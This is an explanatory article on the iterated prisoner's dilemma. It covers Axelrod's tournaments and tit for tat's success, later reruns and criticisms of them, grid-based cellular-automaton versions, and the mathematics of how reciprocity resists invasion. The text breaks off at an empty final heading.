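# The evolution of cooperation in Axelrod's tournaments and in cellular-automaton versions of the iterated prisoner's dilemma

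## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the idea of playing it on a grid

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players meet repeatedly, and each time both choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Game theorists, economists and biologists use the game to study how cooperation can arise among individuals who pursue their own gain and have no authority to enforce agreements. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous with two computer tournaments around 1980, in which a very simple rule of reciprocity, tit for tat, finished first both times. In those tournaments, every program played every other. Axelrod also tried an arrangement in which the players sit on a grid like the squares of a chessboard, play only against their neighbours, and copy whichever neighbour is doing well. Many researchers have since developed this version.

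### The single game

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play what is now called a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker then supplied the story about prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Police hold two partners in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each of them a deal for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both keep silent.

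In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) uses points instead of prison sentences. The table shows the points "you" receive, and reversing the roles gives the other player's.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| You defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 5 and cooperating scores 3. If the other player defects, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. Defection scores more in both cases, so game theorists say it dominates cooperation. The other player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

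This result follows from the order of the payoffs, T > R > P > S. The repeated game also requires 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. With Axelrod's payoffs, 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, so players who take turns average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they get from steady cooperation.

### What repetition changes

In theory, repeating the game a known number of times does not lead to cooperation. Both players should defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to affect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they should defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people rarely play this way. In long games of fixed length, they behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a sign that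 the argument assumes too much about what players know of each other's rationality. Axelrod avoided the problem by leaving the number of rounds open.

Let w be the chance that, after any given round, the same two players meet for another. The first round is certain, the second takes place with probability w, the third with probability w², and so on, so the expected number of rounds is 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w). A game lasts two rounds on average if w is 0.5 and ten if w is 0.9. Axelrod instead introduces w as the weight of the next move relative to the present one. The next move counts for less partly because the players may not meet again and partly because people value later rewards less. The arithmetic is the same. He calls the influence of future rounds on present choices the shadow of the future.

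A strategy for such a game specifies a move, or the probability of each move, for every history the two players might have had. The simplest strategies ignore history. "Always defect" (ALLD) and "always cooperate" (ALLC) make the same move in every round. Tit for tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move.

When tit for tat plays five rounds against always defect, it cooperates in round one and gets 0 points, while the defector gets 5. Tit for tat defects from round two on, and each side gets 1 point a round, so the defector wins 9 to 4. When two tit for tat players meet, both cooperate in round one and then keep repeating each other's cooperation, so each has 15 points after five rounds. The defector outscored its opponent by 5 points but finished 6 points behind each of the tit for tat players, neither of which outscored the other.

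In a game of open length, a player's expected total is the sum of each round's points multiplied by the chance that the round takes place. A defector who meets tit for tat gets T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of T + wP/(1 − w), or 14 points when w is 0.9. The same calculation gives the expected totals below for the other pairings, each for the strategy named at the left.

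| w = 0.9 | against TFT | against ALLC | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| ALLC | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| ALLD | 14 | 50 | 10 |

No row is best in every column, and Axelrod proves that when the future matters enough, no strategy is best regardless of the opponent. He considers two imaginary opponents. Against someone who always defects, the best reply is always to defect. Against someone who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever, the best reply is never to defect, provided w is large enough. With his payoffs, steady cooperation and immediate defection both bring 6 points at w = 1/2, while at w = 0.9 cooperation brings 30 and defection 14. Axelrod contrasts this with chess, where a master can safely assume that the opponent will make the move he fears most. A player who assumes that here will defect from the start and provoke the defection he expected.

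Players in Axelrod's model cannot make binding promises or threats, leave the game, or learn how their partner treats third parties. They need only recognise the partner and remember their past interactions. They do not have to be rational, since a strategy can be a habit, a standard operating procedure, or an inherited response in a bacterium. Because rationality is not required, the same mathematics can describe both people who imitate and organisms that reproduce.

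### A population in which everyone meets everyone

A strategy's fortunes depend on whom it meets, so the next ingredient is a population. In a well-mixed population every player is equally likely to meet every other. To follow such a population over time, Axelrod made the number of copies of a strategy in the next generation proportional to its score in the present one. If the total size stays fixed, the rule becomes:

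new share = old share × (the strategy's score ÷ the population's average score)

Suppose a tenth of a large population uses tit for tat and the rest always defect, with w at 0.9. A tit for tat player meets another a tenth of the time and averages 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 9 = 11.1 points. A defector averages 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.4. The population average is 10.47, so tit for tat's share rises from 10 per cent to about 10.6 in one generation. Growth speeds up as tit for tat players meet each other more often. From an even split, their share rises to about 62 per cent in a single generation.

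When players meet only once, by contrast, cooperation dies out. Suppose a share c of them cooperate and the rest defect. A cooperator then averages 3c points and a defector 5c + (1 − c), or 1 + 4c. The defector always leads by 1 + c, so the share of cooperators shrinks from any starting point. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) uses this outcome, universal defection, as the baseline for measuring the effect of a grid.

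### Putting the players on a grid

Few real populations mix so thoroughly. Axelrod points out that nations, businesses, tribes and birds deal mostly with those nearby, and neighbours can also see and imitate each other's success. The space can also be abstract. Soft drinks are neighbours if they contain similar amounts of sugar and caffeine, and election candidates are neighbours if they hold similar positions. Strategies can spread between fixed sites when players imitate a neighbour, or when the offspring of a successful player take over the site next door.

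The natural tool for this is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a limited number of states. A rule sets each cell's next state based only on its surroundings. In the prisoner's dilemma version, each cell holds one player, and the cell's state is that player's strategy.

Such a model needs a rule for who counts as a neighbour, and Hauert describes the two usual choices. The von Neumann neighbourhood is the four cells to the north, east, south and west, and the Moore neighbourhood is the eight cells a chess king could reach in one move. The choice affects how fast a strategy can spread as well as how many opponents each player has. With four neighbours, a strategy needs at least twice as long to spread a given number of cells diagonally as along a row. In most models players copy from the same cells they play against, though a modeller can use a different neighbourhood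 for each.

Most models wrap the edges of the grid, so that a cell at the far right neighbours the corresponding cell at the far left, and likewise for top and bottom. Every player then has the same number of opponents. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter on programming these models, does not wrap the edges, so most players have eight neighbours, those on a side have five, and those in a corner have three. Players at the border therefore total their scores over fewer games than the rest.

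The update rule determines how a player changes strategy after the scores are counted. The most common rule in the early work is "imitate the best", in which each player adopts the strategy of whoever scored highest among itself and its neighbours. If there is a tie, Hauert has the player keep its own strategy, while the rule in *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* picks at random among the top scorers. Other rules are more random and may even let a player copy someone who scored lower.

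The last choice is when players update their strategies. Under synchronous updating, all players change at once. The program must work out and store every player's next strategy before switching any of them, since otherwise some players would copy a strategy that a neighbour had just adopted and not yet played. Under asynchronous updating, players change one or a few at a time, in random order. Synchronous updating suits populations whose generations do not overlap, such as insects that breed once a year and die, and asynchronous updating suits populations whose generations overlap.

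Under these rules, a player's next strategy depends on its neighbours' scores, which depend in turn on the neighbours' own neighbours. Hauert counts 13 cells that can affect that strategy in the von Neumann neighbourhood and 25 in the Moore neighbourhood. With two strategies, 13 cells can form 8,192 different arrangements, and 25 cells can form more than 33 million. Researchers therefore mostly simulate games on a grid, whereas they can solve an equation for a well-mixed population with two strategies.

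One generation is easy to work out by hand on a five-by-five grid with wrapped edges, where each player has four neighbours and w is 0.9. Four players in a two-by-two block use tit for tat, and the other 21 always defect.

First, each player plays its four neighbors. Each tit for tat player has two tit for tat neighbors and two defecting neighbors, so it scores 30 + 30 + 9 + 9 = 78 points. Eight defectors touch the block along one side, so each plays one tit for tat player and three defectors and scores 14 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 44. The other thirteen defectors play only defectors and score 40.

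Each player then compares its score with its neighbours'. The four tit for tat players have no neighbour with more than 78 points, so they keep their strategy. Each of the eight defectors along the block's sides has a tit for tat neighbour with 78 points and switches to tit for tat. The other thirteen defectors have only defectors as neighbours, none with more than 44 points, and go on defecting. All the changes happen at once, and the second generation begins with twelve tit for tat players, up from four.

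On the grid, tit for tat went from 16 per cent of the population to 48 per cent in one step. In a large well-mixed population with the same starting share and the same w, Axelrod's proportional rule would have taken it only to about 18 per cent. Members of the block met each other more often than they would have in random meetings, but geography explains only part of the difference, because the copying rule changed too. Under proportional growth, a small lead in score produces a small gain in numbers, whereas under imitate the best, a one-point lead is enough to convert a neighbour. Starting positions also matter, since a single tit for tat player among defectors would have scored 36 against its neighbours' 44 and switched to defection at once.

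Moving from the tournament to the grid thus changes several things at once, and a result from one setting need not hold in the other. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a long review for physicists by Szabó and Fáth, is mainly about how the pattern of contacts between players changes their long-run behaviour. Axelrod's best-known conclusions, that tit for tat does well against a wide range of rivals and that retaliation can keep defectors out of a cooperative population, came from settings where everyone could meet everyone. Some of them may depend on that condition and fail when players meet only their neighbours.

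## Axelrod's two tournaments and why tit for tat won

### The first tournament

Axelrod set up his tournaments to find out how a person should play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Psychologists had already run hundreds of experiments with it, but almost all their subjects were new to the game. Axelrod instead invited people who had studied it to write computer programs that chose each move based on the history of the game so far. Most of those he invited had published on game theory or on the prisoner's dilemma itself.

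Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen entries. Every program played every other in a round robin, and each also played a copy of itself and a program called RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. Each game lasted 200 moves, and Axelrod ran the round robin five times to reduce the effect of chance. He ranked the programs by their average score over all 15 opponents.

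Two programs that cooperate throughout score 600 points each in such a game, and two that defect throughout score 200. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504. Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, submitted it. An entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500, and RANDOM finished last with 276. Most entrants already knew that tit for tat was strong, because Axelrod had sent them an account of a preliminary tournament in which it came second. Many tried to improve it, but none of their versions did as well.

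Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, presented the results as a primer on how to play. The clearest lesson was that programs did better if they were never the first to defect. Axelrod called such programs nice, though for this tournament he allowed them to defect first in the last couple of moves. The top eight programs were all nice and the other seven were not. The nice programs averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others scored 401.

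The eight nice programs cooperated with each other almost to the end, so each scored about 600 points against the other seven and against its own copy. Their ranking therefore depended on their scores against the programs that were not nice, mostly the two that Axelrod calls kingmakers. One of these, by Leslie Downing, estimated how likely the opponent was to cooperate after its own cooperation and after its own defection, then chose the moves that would score best in the long run. Both estimates started at one half, as if the opponent did not respond to its moves, so it defected on the first two moves. Tit for tat's replies quickly raised the program's estimate of what cooperation would bring, and tit for tat scored 597 against it. James Friedman's program, which cooperates until the opponent first defects and then always defects, scored 207. Against the other kingmaker, by James Graaskamp,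 tit for tat scored 597 and Friedman's program 307.

If the two kingmakers are removed from the published table and every other score is left unchanged, an entry by Rudy Nydegger leads with an average of 515. Tit for tat falls to 490, last of the eight nice programs.

Occasional defection did not help either. Johann Joss entered a version of tit for tat that defected 10 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated. In the game Axelrod prints, it and tit for tat cooperated for five moves before Joss's program defected on the sixth. Tit for tat retaliated on the seventh, Joss's program retaliated on the eighth, and the two kept alternating defections. On move 25 Joss's program defected again unprovoked, and from then on both defected on every move. Joss's program won 241 to 236, but each could have scored 600 by cooperating throughout. Axelrod calls this back-and-forth retaliation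 an echo. He thinks most entrants overlooked it because they counted the gain from a defection and perhaps the retaliation, but not their own program's response to the retaliation.

Axelrod also found three rules that would have outscored tit for tat had anyone entered them. One was tit for two tats, the sample program he had sent entrants to show the required format. It defects only after two defections in a row, and would have averaged 532 points. The winner of the preliminary tournament would have averaged 520. Downing's program would have averaged 542 if it had started by assuming that opponents respond to its moves. Axelrod concluded that even experts had been too competitive and too slow to forgive.

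### The second tournament

One tournament was limited evidence, since a program's success depends on which others enter. For a second tournament, Axelrod sent his analysis to the first entrants, advertised in magazines for users of small computers, and invited new programs. He received 62 from six countries, and RANDOM brought the field to 63. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. Anyone could submit any program, even one written by someone else, but only Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat.

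Some programs in the first tournament had used the known length of 200 moves to defect near the end. Entrants to the second were told that each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which makes w, the chance of another move, 0.99654. Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves, an average of 151) and used them for every pair, instead of drawing a random ending for each game. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would each score 453 points in a game of average length.

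Tit for tat won again, with 434.7 points, and Danny Champion's entry came second with 433.9. Of the 62 entries, 39 were nice, including 14 of the top 15 but only one of the bottom 15.

After the first tournament, some entrants concluded that a rule should be nice and forgiving, and others that forgiving rules could be exploited. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, which would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second, partly because of David Gladstein's program TESTER. TESTER defects on the first move. If its opponent ever defects, TESTER cooperates once and then plays tit for tat. Otherwise, it cooperates twice and then defects on every other move. Tit for two tats never retaliates, because TESTER never defects against it twice in a row. TESTER alternately scores 5 and 3 points, while tit for two tats scores 0 and 3, averaging 1.5 a move. Tit for tat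 retaliates on the second move, so TESTER stops exploiting it and the two cooperate almost throughout.

Another program, Craig Feathers's TRANQUILIZER, cooperates for a dozen or two moves before it defects, then defects more often if the opponent doesn't retaliate. It too scored well against forgiving rules. But TRANQUILIZER finished 27th and TESTER 46th, because their gains against those rules did not make up for the points they lost when other rules retaliated.

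Play was generally much more cooperative in the second tournament than in the first. Excluding RANDOM, the entrants' average score rose from 2.10 to 2.60 points a move. Steady mutual defection earns 1 point a move and steady mutual cooperation earns 3. Axelrod credits the entrants' foresight for the improvement. The share of nice entries rose only a little, from 8 of 14 to 39 of 62, so much of the improvement probably came from programs that recovered better after a defection.

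### Would it have kept winning?

Axelrod tested how far tit for tat's second victory depended on the mix of entrants. He found that a program's scores against five of the others accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in overall scores. He treated each of the five as representing a type of opponent, and the unexplained variation as a sixth. He then recalculated the tournament six times, each time giving one type five times its original weight. Tit for tat won five of these and came second in the other, behind a program that had originally finished 49th.

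For his other test, he simulated future tournaments. All 63 rules started with equal shares of a well-mixed population, and the shares then changed by the proportional growth rule described earlier. By the fifth generation the eleven lowest-ranked rules had shrunk to half their starting share, and by the fiftieth the bottom third had virtually disappeared.

Paul Harrington's program, which had come eighth in the tournament, was the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice. It mostly played tit for tat but sometimes defected to find out what it could get away with, and it did well against weak programs. In the simulation, its share grew for about two hundred generations. Then the programs it exploited became rare, its average score fell, and by generation 1,000 it had died out too. Tit for tat led from the start and at generation 1,000 was still growing faster than any other rule.

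Axelrod calls this simulation ecological rather than evolutionary because it introduces no new rules. It shows that tit for tat's score did not depend on programs that would soon have died out. He used a proof to answer the separate question of whether a population of tit for tat players could keep out a newcomer designed to exploit it.

### The properties Axelrod drew out

Axelrod concluded from this that a good rule is nice. It is also provocable, meaning that it retaliates promptly after an uncalled-for defection, and forgiving, meaning that it cooperates again once the other player does. It is simple enough for others to understand, and its user should not envy the other player's score.

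When Axelrod had pairs of his students play for several dozen moves, he told them to collect as many points as they could, as if each were worth a dollar, and to ignore whether the other player had more. They compared scores anyway. Sooner or later one defected to get ahead, the other defected to avoid falling behind, and both ended up with less. Tit for tat never defects more often than its opponent, so it ended every game level or slightly behind, yet it won both tournaments.

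The value of provocability surprised Axelrod, who began the project thinking that one should be slow to anger. Programs like TESTER convinced him that the longer a defection goes unanswered, the more reason the other player has to repeat it.

The evidence for these properties is uneven. Niceness has the strongest support, since it separated high scorers from low scorers in both tournaments. The best amount of forgiveness depended on the other entrants, and the rule that would have won the first tournament came 24th in the second. The case for simplicity is the weakest, because short programs did no better on average than long ones in either tournament. Axelrod argues that an opponent who can see how tit for tat works will also see that cooperation is the best reply, whereas a very complicated rule can look random and give nobody a reason to cooperate. But he adds that this helps only where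 others expect to meet tit for tat and can recognise it. His entrants had all read about it, and many had designed their programs with it in mind.

### Rerunning the second tournament

For decades nobody could check these results directly. The code for the first tournament is lost. The entrants' Fortran code for the second survives, but the program that ran the tournament does not. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code to compile and connected it to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They could then run the original programs, whereas earlier researchers often had to rewrite old strategies from incomplete descriptions.

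Some programs make random choices, so two runs of the tournament can end differently. Axelrod played each pairing once at each of five game lengths. Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times with the same lengths. Tit for tat had the highest average, 2.88 points a move, and won about 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in 1980, averaged 2.86 and won about 31 per cent. Tit for tat was therefore the most likely winner in that field, but with different random numbers another program might well have won.

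Borufsen's program is a more elaborate tit for tat that can break out of alternating defections and runs of mutual defection. Every 25 moves, it checks how often the opponent has cooperated and switches to defecting if the opponent looks random or very uncooperative.

Forty of the 63 programs changed rank in the rerun, most by no more than three places. The largest drop was Champion's, from second to twelfth. His program cooperates for ten moves and plays tit for tat for fifteen. After that it forgives most defections, retaliating only with some probability and only against an opponent that has cooperated less than 60 per cent of the time. The program counts the opponent's cooperative moves, but Knight and colleagues found that the code never reset the count before a new game, and they corrected this for their rerun. If Axelrod ran each game separately, the error would have done no harm in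 1980, so it may not explain why the program did so much better then.

Across the reruns, players cooperated on 75 per cent of moves, and the leading programs cooperated almost perfectly with each other. Knight and colleagues find this unsurprising, because many entrants had designed their programs to resemble tit for tat or work well with it.

Knight and colleagues next asked what would have happened if a few more people had entered. The library held 209 strategies that had not taken part, and they tried every possible group of one, two, three or four of them, nearly 79 million tournaments. With one addition, tit for tat won 177 of the 209 tournaments, or 85 per cent. Borufsen's program won 31, the program by Jim Graaskamp and Ken Katzen won one, and none of the added strategies won. Tit for tat won 72 per cent of tournaments with two additions, 61 per cent with three and 75 per cent with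 four. They do not explain the dip. These percentages are not comparable with the 63 per cent above, which reflects chance differences between runs. Here they used scores from 250 repeats of each game length, so the percentages mainly reflect which strategies joined.

Tit for tat is hard to displace as long as most opponents come from the original field. But when Knight and colleagues put all 272 strategies in one tournament, tit for tat finished 57th. The best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place, and overall cooperation fell to about 63 per cent.

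Machine training produced eleven of the fifteen strategies that ranked above Borufsen's. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) describe making strategies of this kind in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their algorithms start with many candidates, vary them, and keep moving towards whatever scores best. The researchers trained the strategies against more than 170 opponents, including many classic strategies. Many of those opponents were probably also in the 272-strategy tournament, so the trained strategies' lead there is weaker evidence of how they would do against unfamiliar opponents.

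In *A new preprint*, a blog post about the work, Knight argues that tit for tat's resilience to a few extra entrants shows how well that one field suited it, not that the rule is strong, and that generalising from that field is a mistake. This goes a little too far, because a rule that does well among people who value reciprocity is some use to anyone who expects to deal with such people. But Knight is right that the tournament does not show how common they are.

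### Adding errors

In the tournaments, every move came out as intended and both players saw it correctly. Real interactions are less reliable, so Axelrod reran the first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misperceive the other's move. Players defected much more often, but tit for tat still came first. A misunderstanding often led it into a long series of alternating retaliations, but a second misunderstanding could end the series. Many rival strategies were less forgiving and stayed in conflict longer.

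When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1 per cent chance of each move flipping, tit for tat dropped from first to 28th. A program by Mark Batell that had come 47th in 1980 took first place. Borufsen's program finished in the top ten. The table shows tit for tat's rank in each field.

| Field | No errors | 1% errors | 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tournament, 15 rules (Axelrod) | 1st | 1st | not run |
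| Second tournament, 63 rules (Knight and colleagues) | 1st | 28th | not run |
| Expanded field, 272 rules (Knight and colleagues) | 57th | 70th | 69th |

The reruns differ slightly in the kind of error, since a flipped move changes that round's points and a misperceived move does not. Tit for tat responds the same way to both because it only copies what the opponent appears to have done last. The difference in opponents probably matters more. Few programs in the first tournament could end a cycle of retaliation. By the second, entrants had read Axelrod's account of these echoes, and some had included ways to end them. These additions gave little advantage in games without errors but a large one when every game had errors.

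When errors were added, cooperation in the second tournament fell from 75 to 65 per cent of moves. The winner cooperated on 61 per cent and tit for tat on 70 per cent, so tit for tat was now more cooperative than the field as a whole and scored less because of it. In the expanded field, the best of the original programs did better with errors than without, finishing fifth when 1 per cent of moves went wrong and third when 5 per cent did. Knight and colleagues note that the test is a little unfair to the 1980 entrants, many of whom would have built in some correction for errors if the rules had mentioned errors. Still, Axelrod's rerun does not show that tit for tat copes well with mistakes in general, because it did so only in the smaller and less forgiving field.

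### Format and scoring

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) argue in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that tit for tat's victories depended on the tournament's format, scoring method and payoffs, and that Axelrod justified none of these choices. The first author, Amnon Rapoport, is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit for tat. Amnon and William Stein wrote a program that came sixth in the first tournament.

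To test the format, a reanalysis used the scores from the first tournament to replay it in two stages. The 15 programs played in three groups of five, and the three group winners then played a final round robin. The replay covered all 756,756 possible ways of forming the groups. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, 42 per cent of the time, but won only 11 per cent of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 per cent and Stein and Rapoport's 25 per cent.

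The reason lies in the last moves of the game. Against tit for tat, both of these programs scored 600 points and left it with 595. Those totals result if both sides cooperate for 198 moves and the program then defects on the last two, since 198 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 600 and 198 × 3 + 0 + 1 = 595. Finalists were nearly always nice programs, which score almost the same with each other, so a few points gained at the end could decide the title. In one example that Rapoport and colleagues describe, the top program won by a single point. This advantage exists only if players know which move is the last, and in the second tournament they did not. The replay is therefore poor evidence that Tideman and Chieruzzi's program is the better rule for open-ended dealings, but it is good evidence that tit for tat's first place in 1980 depended on the kingmakers, which rarely survive to a final. The recalculation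 without them, given above, supports the same conclusion.

Their second complaint is that Axelrod ranked programs by points instead of wins, whereas chess tournaments count games won, not pieces captured. Tit for tat outscored none of its opponents in the first tournament, so a ranking by wins puts it last. Across the 15 programs in that tournament, the ranking by wins bears no relation to the ranking by points. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, those that ranked higher by wins tended to rank lower by points.

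Axelrod had already answered this objection. If players want only to finish ahead of each other, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Always defecting is then the best strategy whatever the value of w. A note to his book also defines the goal as the highest possible average over all the opponents one will meet, although Rapoport and colleagues say he left it undefined. Their stronger point is that ranking programs by average score makes a program's rank depend on games it does not play. Defections between Downing's program and the other nice programs lowered those programs' averages, which helped tit for tat finish first without affecting its own average.

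Their third argument, about payoffs, is partly a conjecture. They suggest that tit for tat might lose if a single defection lost the victim far more points than cooperation could win back, for example if exploiting a cooperator earned 200, being exploited earned −200, and mutual cooperation earned 1. They did not run that tournament, but they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz, published in 2011, in which different payoffs produced different winners.

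### What an average over all opponents rewards

In the broadest test of what makes a strategy successful, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper compared 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all kinds (*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, 2024). A 2020 version of the paper puts the number of tournaments at 45,686. Some included errors in play and some had matches that ended at random, so the comparison does not depend on a single set of competitors or rules.

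The traits they found among the winners partly differ from Axelrod's list. Niceness still helps, but only where there are no errors or the players know that the game will be long. Reciprocity still matters, but a strategy should retaliate quickly in short games and be generous where errors occur. Contrary to Axelrod's advice, successful strategies were a little envious, and complicated ones could do well. Successful strategies also adapted to their surroundings and cooperated about as often as the average player in the tournament, a trait that Axelrod did not list.

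Adapting in this way works because of how a round robin is scored. Every opponent counts equally towards the average, even a foolish program that nobody is likely to use again. A strategy does well by getting decent results against as many kinds of opponent as possible, even if it loses narrowly to each of them. In Axelrod's fields, where most opponents would cooperate if treated well and retaliate if not, tit for tat did this better than any other entry. In a field with more weak programs, a strategy that exploits them and still cooperates with the strong ones can score higher, as the machine-trained strategies did. The average also doesn't reflect how a program got its points. The winner of the 2004 anniversary tournament, entered by a team at Southampton University, relied on teamwork between entries instead of reciprocity. Critics said this broke the spirit of a game in which the prisoners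 cannot communicate.

In Axelrod's ecological simulation, opponents counted for more in a player's average score as they spread and for less as they died out, but every player still faced the whole population. When he later put the same 63 rules on a grid, each player's score came from its four neighbours, and a player only had to outscore those around it to spread.

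## How retaliation protects cooperation when everyone meets everyone

In both tournaments, tit for tat met only the submitted programs. A whole population using it would face a harder test, because sooner or later someone would try whatever works best against it. Axelrod developed a theory of that test in two 1981 articles, one for political scientists and one in *Science*, written with the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton. The third chapter of his book explains the theory.

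### Keeping out a newcomer

Axelrod took his method from John Maynard Smith. It starts with a large population in which everyone uses the same strategy and adds one newcomer who uses another. The newcomer meets only natives, and the natives almost always meet each other. If the newcomer scores more against a native than natives score against each other, Axelrod says its strategy invades. He calls a strategy collectively stable if no other strategy can invade it. Such a strategy is a best reply to itself, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

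In a population of tit for tat players, everyone gets R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − w). A newcomer can beat that only by defecting at some point. Tit for tat's next move depends only on the other player's last one, so the best move against it depends only on whether it is about to cooperate or defect. The best plan against it therefore repeats a cycle of one or two moves. Steady cooperation only equals the natives' score, so Axelrod had to check two other plans, always defecting and alternating between defection and cooperation.

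The first is always to defect. By the formula given earlier, the newcomer does no better than the natives when

T + wP/(1 − w) ≤ R/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The second plan is to alternate, defecting first and then cooperating while tit for tat retaliates. The newcomer gets T, S, T, S and so on, and does no better than the natives when

(T + wS)/(1 − w²) ≤ R/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

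Tit for tat is collectively stable when w is at least the larger of these two fractions. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first is 1/2 and the second is 2/3, so w must be at least 2/3, which means the game must last at least three rounds on average. The table shows what each plan earns against tit for tat.

| Newcomer's plan | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 2/3 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
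| Tit for tat, like the natives | 3.75 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 | 30 |
| Always defect | 5.25 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 14 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5.21 | 6.67 | 7.81 | 9 | 26.3 |

With these payoffs, the alternator is the more dangerous opponent. After each defection it spends one round as the sucker and then defects again, while a player who always defects gets only mutual defection from the second round on. Always defecting does better only when w is below 1/4.

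Harsher retaliation protects cooperation in shorter games. James Friedman's strategy in the first tournament never forgives a defection, so an alternator can exploit it only once. It is collectively stable when w ≥ 1/2, so at w = 0.6 it keeps out every newcomer while tit for tat does not. A more lenient strategy may not be stable for any w. Axelrod proves that a nice strategy can be collectively stable only if the other player's first defection can provoke it to retaliate at some later point. Tit for two tats ignores isolated defections, so a newcomer who defects every other round, much as TESTER did in the second tournament, outscores the natives for any value of w.

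Retaliation need not copy the other player's move exactly. Axelrod quotes a British officer on French troops in a quiet sector of the First World War, who fired two shots for every one that came over but never fired first. He also proves that a collectively stable strategy must defect whenever the other player has already scored so much that exploiting it once more would put that player ahead of the natives, even if the strategy defected forever afterwards. Nice strategies have the most room to be generous, because natives who always cooperate with each other set the highest score for a newcomer to beat.

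A strategy that is willing to cooperate first can resist invasion only if w, the chance that two players will meet again, is large enough. In Axelrod's example, when a manufacturer is close to bankruptcy, even its best customers start to refuse payment, complaining of defects or late delivery, because they no longer expect to buy from it again. Colleagues likewise have less reason to cooperate with a member of Congress they expect to lose the next election.

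### Why a lone reciprocator fails

Retaliation protects existing cooperation but does not start it. In a population that always defects, the natives get P in every round. A lone tit for tat player gets S in the first round and P from then on, so it finishes P − S (one point) behind, however long the game lasts. No other lone newcomer can outscore the natives either, because cooperating with someone who always defects only loses points. Always defect is therefore collectively stable for every value of w.

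When w is at least 2/3, a population can thus be stable with everyone cooperating or with everyone defecting. García and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that the starting mix of strategies determines which state a large population reaches. Axelrod needed some way for a population of defectors to reach the cooperative state.

### Arriving in clusters

His answer was that newcomers might arrive together. Suppose a few tit for tat players enter a large population of defectors, and a proportion p of each one's meetings are with other tit for tat players. At w = 0.9 they score 30 points with each other and 9 with a defector, while defectors score 10 with each other. The newcomers do better when

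30p + 9(1 − p) > 10, or p > 1/21.

Reciprocators outscore defectors if more than one in 21 of their meetings is with another reciprocator, because each of those meetings earns them 20 points more than defectors get, while each meeting with a defector earns them only one point less.

Axelrod proves that no strategy can invade always defect with a smaller p than tit for tat needs. The strategies that match it also cooperate only once with a defector and always with players using the same strategy. Players who always cooperate need much more clustering. They get nothing from defectors, so they need 30p > 10, which means more than a third of their meetings must be with each other. This threshold is the same for every value of w because they keep cooperating with players who exploit them.

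As the newcomers multiply, they need less clustering. Suppose that everyone meets at random and tit for tat players make up a share q of the population. They now meet each other with probability q, but so do defectors meet them, and a defector scores 14 against tit for tat in place of the usual 10. Tit for tat does better when

30q + 9(1 − q) > 14q + 10(1 − q), or q > 1/17.

In a population of 1,000, this means 59 tit for tat players. Above that number they spread without help, but below it they need to meet each other more often than they would by chance. Repeating the calculation for other values of w shows that both thresholds fall quickly as games get longer.

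| w | Average rounds | Meetings with own kind needed by a tiny cluster | Share of the population needed under random meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1/5 | no share is enough |
| 2/3 | 3 | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1/11 | 1/7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1/21 | 1/17 |
| 0.99654 (second tournament) | 289 | 1/579 | 1/575 |

For the last case Axelrod's text gives one meeting in a thousand as enough, which is too low by his own formula.

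Clusters of defectors cannot invade a cooperative population in the same way. A cluster's average score combines what its members get from each other and from natives. Nice natives get R from each other in every round, and no strategy can average more than that against its own kind. So a nice strategy that can keep out a single newcomer can also keep out a cluster. Axelrod concluded that reciprocity could take over a population of defectors and then hold its position.

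### Ties, and why cooperation can still collapse

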